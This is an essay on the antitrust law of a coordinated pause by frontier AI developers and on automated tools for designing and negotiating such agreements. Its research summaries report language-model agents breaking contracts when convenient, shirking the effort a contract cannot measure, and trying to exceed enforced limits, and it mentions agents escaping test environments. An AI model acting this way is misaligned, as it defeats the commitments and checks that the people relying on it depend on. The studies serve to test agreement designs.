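Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 US law, forbids contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Judges usually decide what is unreasonable under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They skip the weighing for a few kinds of agreement that nearly always do harm, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. These are illegal per se, or in themselves, whatever the companies' motives.

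A joint pause in developing and releasing models looks a lot like an output limit. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the terms that would make a pause work also help prove that competitors made an agreement.

| Part of the contract | Why the parties want it | What it helps a plaintiff to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Binding promise | Each can rely on the others | The competitors had an agreement |
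| Notice of a failed test | Everyone knows when to pause | They coordinated their timing |
| Checking | Nobody can cheat in secret | Each one's restraint depended on the others' |
| Penalties | Cheating doesn't pay | They meant the promise to bind |

Developers who left the terms of a slowdown unwritten or vague could still lose an antitrust case. Courts can infer an agreement from conduct, especially when several rivals do something that would cost each of them money unless the others did it too, as slowing down in a race would. Unwritten or vague terms would also make the agreement weaker.

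### Safety as a defence

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this race-to-the-bottom argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so an industry couldn't defend a restraint by arguing that competition was bad for its customers.

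Even if a pacing agreement escapes the per se rule, the decision limits what judges may weigh under the rule of reason. They can count a benefit to competition, such as a better product, but probably not a lower chance of catastrophe that comes from competing less. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that if courts accept such a trade, they could end up weighing many other social and economic goals too.

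Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if a failed test triggered the pause and somebody monitored it, because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any sale. That distinction from the engineers' case is weaker than it looks, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. Existing regulation might be a stronger distinction. States license engineers and enforce building codes, so the public had some protection without the society's ban, while far fewer rules govern the training of frontier models. But a judge could just as easily conclude that Congress should write the missing rules.

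### Three ways to pause

The risk depends on the design, and Felstead compares several versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. By this reasoning, Anthropic's delay of its next model would be lawful if the company chose it alone.

A conditional promise to slow down is more awkward under antitrust law, because the condition that protects a company from being the only careful one also makes its pause look like one side of a deal. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if others verifiably did so is not an agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act unless someone accepts it. However, the FTC has treated some unaccepted invitations to collude as unfair competition under section 5 of the FTC Act.

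A shared auditor would contract separately with each developer, test its models and order pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A judge might look past the separate contracts if each developer signed because it knew that the others would. To lower the risk, the auditor could pause only the model that failed and publish a description of the danger, leaving rivals to decide for themselves whether to pause. But the developer that failed might then pause alone, which is the problem that coordinated pausing is meant to solve.

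A formal pact carries the most risk because the companies promise each other that they will hold back products. It would be easier to defend as part of a real joint project, since judges may apply the rule of reason to a restriction that a legitimate collaboration needs. For example, three developers who built a safety test together could perhaps agree not to release a model while the test was running on it. A general limit on how fast each of them trains models would be much harder to justify this way.

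Legal risk also changes the payoffs. In the two-firm prisoner's dilemma, a successful contract raised each firm's payoff from 1 to 3, so an expected legal bill above 2 would more than cancel the gain. A company can face a large bill even if it wins. Felstead mentions years of litigation, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal decisions about whom to sue.

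### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first such case on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They are asking for a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they prove).

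*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, built their complaint almost entirely from executives' public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and the supportive replies that day from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as acceptance. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they also date the coordination to July, when the *Pacing the Frontier* letter described competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

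The plaintiffs also use the companies' public statements against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a "narrow waiver" from the government. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint presents Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. If judges accept this argument, companies will have a reason to stop asking publicly whether their safety plans are legal.

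The plaintiffs claim that slower progress harms them by reducing the value of a paid subscription, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a jury finds that a slowdown made a year's service worth 5 per cent less. Each subscriber has lost $12, for a total of $240 million. American antitrust law trebles the damages to $720 million, and any one defendant can be liable for the whole sum.

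Proving that loss would be difficult because the executives had not named a limit or a date, and Google kept releasing models. A jury would have to imagine the better models that subscribers would otherwise have had. The evidence of an agreement is also weak, because Amodei proposed coordination that he said would need government help, and supporting a proposal is different from accepting its terms. Lehane's remark seems more dangerous for the defendants, since the plaintiffs could ask what the companies had discussed during those weeks.

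The plaintiffs accept that AI development may need to slow down, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

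SpaceXAI tried to split off from the other defendants and take its dispute to arbitration, but the plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). The ruling left open whether the companies had an agreement and, if so, whether it was illegal.

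By then some of the same companies were being sued for not slowing down. On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the court ordered all five to stop, obeying would not be an antitrust conspiracy. West Basin's groundwater users ended their pumping race with a court judgment that bound everyone, although they had negotiated its main terms themselves.

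### The dispute over an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked only for protection for certain conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted to keep new competitors out. A slowdown by itself would do the opposite by letting companies that hadn't joined catch up. Ferguson's suspicion is most plausible when the companies that want the exemption also help write the safety rules.

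The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety, but said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The department is considering new guidance. Two antitrust enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said existing laws already covered dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, said companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

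Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the experts surveyed by the Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption, and one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many wanted guidance from the agencies, and at least one thought that explicit coordination needed either guidance or an exemption. Felstead opposes a general exemption but argues that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation and that a narrow mechanism should protect such cooperation.

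Part of the disagreement arises because "safety cooperation" can mean either warning other companies about security flaws or agreeing with them on how fast to train models. Kanter is probably right that companies can already share such warnings, but Professional Engineers is the greatest obstacle to agreements on training speed. Kanter also claims that companies can be safe without coordinating, which assumes that a careful company can withstand being overtaken by its rivals.

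### Lawful routes in the United States

A developer can reduce its legal risk in several ways, but most of them protect shared safety work better than they protect an agreement to slow down.

| Route | Shared tests and warnings | Shared limit on pace | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Yes, if described in the request | Only if the department accepts the plan | None |
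| Guidance like the 2014 cybersecurity statement | Yes | Probably not | None, though it may persuade a judge |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Generally not | Limits damages to the actual loss |
| Narrow waiver passed by Congress | If the waiver includes them | If the waiver includes it | Yes, within its terms |
| Law that imposes the limit | If the law requires them | Yes | Yes, for what the law requires |

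Before carrying out a plan, companies can describe it to the Justice Department and request a business review letter saying whether the department intends to sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. This kind of review would suit a shared auditor, because the companies could submit the actual contracts and redesign whatever the department disliked. A favourable letter doesn't bind courts, states or subscribers, and the department can change its mind. One of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies, which would matter a good deal to companies whose models change every few months.

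The FTC and the Justice Department issued their cybersecurity statement in 2014 to reassure companies that wanted to warn each other about attacks. It covers technical information, such as the signs of a known threat and ways to defend against it, and distinguishes it from information about prices, output and business plans. A similar statement on AI could let developers share how their agents escaped from a test environment, what damage followed and which safeguards worked. According to Mondaq's analysis, this model is unlikely to extend to release dates or the pace of development.

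The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk for companies that do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of it risk paying only the actual loss, which in the subscription example would cut the bill from $720 million to $240 million. But the act generally doesn't protect terms that restrict a member's own separate research, so it could cover a joint laboratory for safety tests without covering a promise by each member to train more slowly. The law firm Holland & Knight therefore describes the act's protection as partial, and notes that a court would see a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

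Only Congress could grant a waiver, because agencies can interpret existing exemptions but can't create new ones. Informal approval from officials isn't enough either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape liability for fixing prices just because government employees had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it. So the White House Accord gives its signatories no antitrust protection, even if officials would like them to cooperate. Congress set a useful precedent in cybersecurity when it followed the 2014 statement with a 2015 law that exempted certain exchanges of threat information. A waiver for pacing could be equally narrow, with an expiry date, published terms and an official at every meeting to keep the talks away from prices and customers.

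Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires every developer to stop at certain thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei's proposed waiting period would work this way. Companies can also lobby for such a law together, since American courts protect joint petitions to the government even when the resulting law would reduce competition. But they would still break antitrust law if they began a joint slowdown before Congress voted.

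### The European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". The European Commission has punished such an agreement even though it involved no price fixing. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The carmakers had made the agreement at technical meetings where they also did legitimate work, and the Commission told them that some of that work, such as discussing quality standards, raised no concerns.

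That agreement held back a technology that would have protected the public, while AI developers would be holding back one that might endanger it. Article 101(3) gives them a place to argue this. It allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It restricts competition no more than necessary.
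- It leaves competition in a substantial part of the market.

Developers could argue that safer models are technical progress, that subscribers, like everyone else, would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, and that companies would still compete on price and service. Necessity would be the hardest condition to meet, because a regulator could ask why each company didn't test its own models for longer. The companies would need evidence of a race in which any company that waited alone would fall too far behind. They would have to prove that they met all four conditions, and if the Commission disagreed, it could fine each company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

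EU competition law gives developers more room to argue for safety than American law does, but it doesn't give them certainty. They can ask the European Commission for informal guidance on a new question, but it may decline to answer, and its guidance doesn't bind the courts. An American waiver would not protect a pact from the Commission if the pact affected competition in Europe. If an American law required each developer to wait, the developers would not need a pact, and the Commission would have no agreement to prosecute.

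## Using automated tools to design and test agreements

The fishers of Alanya needed more than a decade of trial and error to work out their rotation, and the pumpers of West Basin took about 20 years to work out their agreement. AI developers may not have that long to find an effective and lawful pacing agreement. A computer can test thousands of contracts in a day, but somebody first has to describe the contract as a set of adjustable terms and predict how the parties would respond to each version.

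### What a program can search

The adjustable parts might be the number of signatures a contract needs, the size of a fine, the frequency of inspections, payments between the parties, or the share of votes needed to change a rule. The program picks values for them, works out what each party would do under that contract, scores the result and looks for values that score higher.

Suppose the two firms in the prisoner's dilemma want to find the best combination of fine and inspection probability. An inspection always exposes haste and costs each firm 1, and the firms don't get the fines back.

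| Fine | Chance of inspection | What both firms do | Each firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | Rush | −0.2 |
| 2 | 60% | Take care | 2.4 |
| 4 | 30% | Take care | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | Take care | 2.998 |

The program would choose the last contract, and without a limit on the fine, it would keep raising the fine and cutting the inspections. But a firm that earns 3 can't pay a fine of 1,000, so in practice the contract would deter nobody. The model leaves out bankruptcy, so the program's choice is best only if firms can pay any fine.

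Simple arithmetic predicts what these two firms will do. For more complicated agreements, researchers use software that learns by trial and error, neural networks that imitate people, or language models. Some tools also search for the rules themselves. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool in which a language model writes rules as readable code. The rules must meet certain conditions, such as that nobody gains by lying about what they want. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) searches for lists of plain-language rules, ranked by priority, that keep a simulated society stable.

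### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, gave contracts to software agents that each learn to maximize their own reward. In one of their games, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to each other and the apples stop growing. A contract adds three steps:

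1. One agent proposes how much reward the agents will transfer to each other for particular actions.
2. The others accept or refuse, and a single refusal cancels the contract.
3. They play the game, with the transfers if everyone accepted.

An agent in Cleanup can offer to pay for each piece of waste the others remove, because it expects to gain more in apples than it pays.

In the two-firm prisoner's dilemma, a contract could require any firm that rushes to pay its rival 2. If only one firm rushes, it then earns 2 instead of 4, and the payment compensates its careful rival, which earns 2 instead of 0. If both rush, the payments cancel and each still earns 1. Each firm therefore does better by being careful, whatever its rival does.

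Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, with a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the largest possible total reward. (A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that doesn't depend on threats an agent would be unwilling to carry out.) The proof makes strong assumptions:

- Everyone sees the full state of the game, and the contract can depend on that state and on every agent's action. A simpler contract is enough if the next state always reveals who deviated.
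- Transfers can be as large as the most an agent could ever earn. If that is 4 a round, and each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the limit is 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40.
- Nobody can break the contract, because it changes the rewards directly.
- Only one agent can propose a contract.

The proposer also keeps the whole gain. The two firms earn 6 in total with a contract and 1 each without one. The proposer can therefore charge its rival 2 for signing, which leaves the proposer with 5 and the rival with 1. People often resist such terms. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) summarizes human experiments in which the average offer is 40 per cent and players refuse 16 per cent of offers. Limiting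 the transfers would make contracts fairer but might reduce the firms' total earnings. Letting several agents propose contracts can also reduce total earnings, because an agent may use its own contract to improve what it would get by refusing someone else's.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games, with two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts achieved the highest possible total reward at every group size. Agents that trained separately or could only give each other gifts did much worse. In the larger Cleanup groups, ordinary training with contracts worked poorly. The researchers then had the agents practise under random contracts before proposing any, so that they could learn what each contract was worth. In almost every version of the three more complex games, this method did at least as well as a single controller running all the agents.

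The search was narrow, though, because the researchers had already decided what the contract in each game would cover. The proposer chose only one number, such as a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste. Finding the right number is useful, but deciding what to measure is harder for a pacing agreement.

The assumption that nobody breaks a contract also matters. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) found that contracts negotiated by language-model agents could improve on ordinary trading. But in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), such agents broke their contracts when convenient and left out contingencies they could have included. Forbidding breaches, or having the agents deal with each other repeatedly, made them more faithful to their contracts but often left them with much less to gain.

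### What a contract cannot see

In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, a contract can depend on everything that happens. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) considered contracts that can't distinguish between some of the situations they govern. They call a set of future states an "incontractible cell" if the contract can't distinguish between the states and no single combination of actions is best in all of them.

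Suppose two AI developers have a safety agreement that measures capability by a score from pretraining. Both then discover a technique that improves models later in training without changing the score. The technique has a 75 per cent chance of being harmless and a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous. The developers will learn which it is, but their contract can only specify whether they must pause at a given score.

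| | Technique is harmless | Technique is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both continue | 5 each | 0 each |
| Only one continues | 5 for it, 3 for the other | 6 for it, −3 for the other |

Together, the developers do best if they continue when the technique is harmless and pause when it is dangerous, which gives an average total of 9. If the contract lets them continue, they will do so even when the technique is dangerous, because each gains 3 by continuing, whatever the other does. Their average total is then 7.5, compared with 6 if the contract makes them pause. A larger fine would enforce either rule more strictly, but neither rule can raise the average total above 7.5.

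Huang and colleagues proved that a loss of this kind remains under every contract written in the same "language", meaning the set of situations the contract can distinguish. But their result depends mostly on the assumption that no such contract makes the best outcome an equilibrium in all the states that matter. In the example, a different contract could fine a developer 4 only if it continued while the other paused. Pausing together and continuing together would then both be equilibria, and the developers would prefer the right one because they know whether the technique is dangerous. Like the conditional promises between firms A and B, this contract relies on what the parties know without having to describe it.

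The cleverer contract fails if a developer can use the technique secretly. When the technique is dangerous, secret use gains a developer 3 whatever its rival does, and fines on visible conduct don't change that. The developers can recover the remaining loss of 1.5 only by finding a way to detect the technique or by caring about the harm they do to each other. Huang and colleagues recommend building AI agents that care about others' payoffs. In the example, a developer would gain 3 and its rival would lose 6, so the developer would pause if it weighted its rival's loss more than half as heavily as its own gain.

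They tested this with five language models in a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort. Each player chose whether to cooperate and how hard to work, but the contract could see only whether it cooperated. The table gives average scores for the group's welfare, where 100 is the best:

| Contract | Agents told to maximize their own payoff | No instruction | Agents told to maximize the group's payoff |
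|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Written but not enforced | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Enforced by software | 39 | 87 | 100 |

Selfish agents under an enforced contract cooperated about 82 per cent of the time, but they made little effort, so the group gained much less than it could have. When Huang and colleagues removed the hidden effort, the shortfall under enforced contracts fell from 60 points to 16, which could be due to chance. The last column is less informative because it mainly shows that the models followed an instruction to help the group. A developer can't give its rival that instruction, and Huang and colleagues found that even one selfish agent can cause a collapse.

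### A rule that people voted for

Before language models became common in this research, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind tested a machine-designed rule on people in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). They used a game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three received between two and ten each. Players could put coins into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided the fund among them.

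People first played a game under various rules, and neural networks learned to imitate how they played and voted. A program then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. Finally, new groups of people played under both the program's rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to use again.

| Rival rule | Votes for the program's rule |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets an equal share | 66% |
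| Each player gets back what he put in, plus the growth | 61% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of his coins that each player gave | 55% |

The program's rule was similar to the strongest rival rule, but it paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. It did not reliably outperform that rival rule when the players' starting coins were most unequal.

Koster and colleagues also trained a program on virtual players that only maximized their own earnings. When some players started with less, the program took so much from the richest player that he stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Overall, 57 per cent of people preferred the rule based on human behaviour. A program that assumes companies are perfectly rational could similarly design a contract that an important company soon abandons.

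A later study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), changed the program's goal from votes to the players' total earnings. Players now drew on a shared pool that could run dry. They earned about 150 per cent more under the program's rule than under the best of three simple rules. When players gave nothing back, the program usually cut them off for one to five rounds, then tempted them to rejoin with a generous offer. These short, reversible penalties are much like those Elinor Ostrom found in lasting fisheries.

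The team then wrote a simpler rule based on what the program had learned. It paid players roughly in proportion to what they had given back, and shared the money more equally only when the pool was nearly full. Players earned somewhat more under a retrained version of the program, but they found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. Directors and lawyers have to understand a safety agreement before they sign it, so a rule that people can explain may be worth a small loss in performance.

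### Language models that share a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. If the agents take too much, the resource collapses. Each simulation has five agents using the same model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). Even the best model in the 2024 study sustained the resource less than 54 per cent of the time, and communication was important to success.

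More capable models may not be more cooperative. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could pay to punish free riders. Models built for step-by-step reasoning avoided paying for punishment and free-rode more often, which left them and their groups worse off.

Huang and colleagues added contracts to the fishery, with mixed results. Enforced contracts reduced the agents' total gain when the fish grew back at a predictable rate, because the agents set their catch limits too low. They renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28 per cent of rounds, even though the software blocked any catch above it.

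In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own laws as short computer programs. Five agents fished the same lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round to stay in the game. Software tested each proposed law on a copy of the game and showed voters its immediate effects. If a majority approved the law, it applied in every later round. Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight models.

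| How the agents made laws | Survived without starvation, enough fish for five | Survived without starvation, enough fish for only four by the end |
|---|---|---|
| No laws | 52.5% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 75.0% | 2.5% |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | Not tested | 27.5% |
| Majority vote, with a stocked treasury | Not tested | 27.5% |
| One agent could pass laws alone | Not tested | 15.0% |

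The improvement from 52.5 to 75.0 per cent is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When food was short, the agents often proposed laws to save the group by removing a member, but rarely approved them. Rehm then put versions of one such law to repeated votes. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen later and so didn't appear in the preview. Two thirds of the voters in the second case mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so they had noticed it.

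A tool that previews draft agreements could affect which ones pass, at least when language models are voting. Developers might accept a strict limit that takes effect next year more readily than one that stops a named company's model today, and a preview that shows only immediate effects would make the later limit appear to restrict no one.

### What a simulation can prove

Small changes to the instructions can greatly change how agents behave. When food was short, Rehm's agents approved their own removal 91 per cent of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent of the time after one about self-interest. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, varied only the format of the agents' character descriptions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this changed GPT-5.2's cooperation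 rate by up to 76 percentage points, but another model's by only 1. They argue that simulations used to evaluate policies need the strictest checks for such effects.

Language models were also trained on a lot of game theory, so they may repeat a familiar answer instead of responding to the payoffs. Bin Tareaf tested this with an ultimatum game in which a player who refused an offer received 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing, so refusing was better than accepting any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models switched from refusing to accepting at that point, and two moved their threshold in the wrong direction. In another game, most models' first contributions to a common fund were close to those of people, but none matched how people behaved by the end. This is a serious weakness for testing agreements, which usually have to survive many rounds. Bin Tareaf concluded that simulated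 societies can currently support only exploratory claims.

The way researchers present a choice can push AI models toward the textbook game-theory answer. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added numerical payoffs to realistic stories about AI risk, 14 models playing two of the games chose the self-interested equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often on average, and the best outcome for the group 10.6 points less often. A simulation with a payoff table might therefore make a contract look necessary when the same situation described only in words would not.

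DeepMind's virtual players predicted people's behaviour well because they had learned from hundreds of real games with similar rules. No comparable data exists on frontier developers deciding whether to pause. There are only a few such companies, and their circumstances change every few months. A simulation of them depends heavily on guesses about how they value speed, safety and each other's success. Each company also has a reason to misstate its values if a program will use them to set its obligations.

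Someone also has to choose the program's goal. *Internal vs. External* (2026), which compares rules found by automated search with rules that agents adopt by debate, calls the instruction that defines the goal "the single most important prompt". When the risk in Han and colleagues' race is low enough that all the firms earn more by rushing, a program that maximized their earnings would recommend no safety contract. If it also counted harm to bystanders, it might recommend more care. Letting the firms vote on the goal wouldn't settle the matter, because the bystanders would have no vote.

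Simulations are more useful for finding faults in a draft. Before AI developers agreed to a limit on perplexity, for example, they could tell simulated developers to become as capable as possible without breaking it. If some of them found a loophole, as Huang and colleagues' agents did when they cut the effort that their contract couldn't measure, the drafters could check whether a real company could use it too, and close it. Failing to find a loophole would be much weaker evidence that the limit was sound, because a real company would know its own systems better and have far more to gain from finding one.

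## Using automated tools to negotiate agreements and win adoption

Even a contract with no loopholes achieves nothing until the parties agree on its terms and sign it. The economist Ronald Coase thought the cost of bargaining often kept people from settling their conflicts privately. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would always reach the arrangement worth the most to them in total, whatever their initial legal rights.

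One of his examples is a London confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor next door. In 1879 a court let the doctor stop the noise. Suppose the machinery added 150 a year to the confectioner's income and cost the doctor 100. The confectioner could then pay the doctor between 100 and 150 to keep running it. If the court had sided with the confectioner, the doctor would have offered at most 100 to stop the machinery, and the confectioner would have refused. The machinery runs in both cases, and the ruling affects only who ends up richer.

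Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps it. He thought that when smoke affects thousands of people, the cost of doing all this might be so high that government regulation would work better.

### An agent for every homeowner

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could make most of those steps nearly free. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, though he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. In one of his examples, a property developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood and has to find a price that every homeowner will accept.

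| Step | What agents make cheaper | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Find the people affected | Agents can locate each other automatically | Somebody has to decide who counts as affected |
| Learn what each would accept | Each agent already knows its owner's wishes | Owners can exaggerate |
| Haggle | Software can exchange thousands of offers in seconds | Poor owners may sell cheaply because they need cash |
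| Write the contract | Drafting might cost pennies instead of $10,000 | The law has to say who held which right to begin with |
| Check and enforce it | A program can hold the money until the work passes inspection | A court has to deal with a developer who breaks the deal |

Krier accepts most of the right-hand column. He suggests public funding for poor people's agents, and equal votes instead of payments for some community decisions. He leaves courts and the initial allocation of rights to the state.

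His answer to hold-outs is less convincing. Homeowners would privately enter the lowest price they'd take, and a program would combine these into one offer that pays everyone the same amount. Krier says owners would then gain nothing by exaggerating. But suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the building is worth $150,000 to the developer. If all three have to agree, the common price must be $30,000. If the third owner claims to need $40,000, the developer still makes a profit by paying $120,000, and the third owner gets $10,000 more. Krier would also tax owners on the prices they claim, which discourages exaggeration but also penalizes owners who truthfully name a high price because they love the street.

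Making bargaining easier can also lead to too much of it. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) points out that people usually settle because their time is valuable, whereas software can keep many negotiations going for months. When AI made it easy to write job applications, employers received so many that they had more trouble choosing.

Automated negotiation would save frontier AI developers less than it would save Krier's homeowners, because there are only a handful of developers, they know each other, and they can afford lawyers. Their main difficulty is that each may do better by staying out of an agreement. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that reduce demand for each other's products when they automate. In this model, bargaining among many firms fails even when negotiation is free, because automating remains each firm's best choice. Forethought's *Moral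 public goods are a big deal for whether we get* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about goods that everyone values slightly, even if advanced AI also makes promises more credible.

Forethought also describes an odd new way to free-ride. If a program invites only those who care about a good to help pay for it, someone could deliberately stop caring so that the program leaves him out and the others pay. A company can't edit its values like software, but it could appoint directors who sincerely doubt that AI is dangerous. Rivals would then stop expecting the company to sign an agreement and might restrain themselves anyway.

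Enforcement is easiest to automate when software controls the thing for sale. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes agents that would find, negotiate and enforce licences for creative work, keeping each work private until the buyer accepted the terms. This works for files an agent can withhold, but not for a rival's data centre, which it doesn't control. Krier excludes catastrophic risks from his scheme, because no payment could compensate for them and a terrorist won't negotiate. He expects the state to forbid such dangers outright.

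### A mediator that keeps secrets

Two rivals that both want an agreement can still fail to reach one if neither wants to reveal how much it would concede. A developer that admits it could accept a long pause may end up with one, and its rivals may conclude that it is worried about its models. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar problem for a job seeker who wants to ask about maternity leave without seeming to plan on taking it. They propose that both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every permissible question and passing on only the relevant answers.

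A trusted mediator would go further. Each side tells the mediator what terms it would truly accept, and the mediator reveals only whether a deal exists. Suppose developer A would accept a joint pause of two to six weeks, and developer B one of four to twelve weeks. The ranges overlap, so the mediator announces that a deal is possible. If B had insisted on at least eight weeks, the mediator would have announced that there was no deal, and neither developer would have learned how far apart they were.

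The developers still need a rule for choosing the length. Suppose A prefers four weeks, B prefers eight, and the mediator picks the middle of the overlap.

| A reports | B reports | Length of pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 weeks (true) | 4 to 12 weeks (true) | 5 weeks |
| 2 to 4 weeks | 4 to 12 weeks (true) | 4 weeks |
| 2 to 6 weeks (true) | 6 to 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2 to 4 weeks | 6 to 12 weeks | No deal |

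Each developer can move the pause towards its preferred length by understating the range of lengths it would accept, but if both do this, they lose a deal that both wanted.

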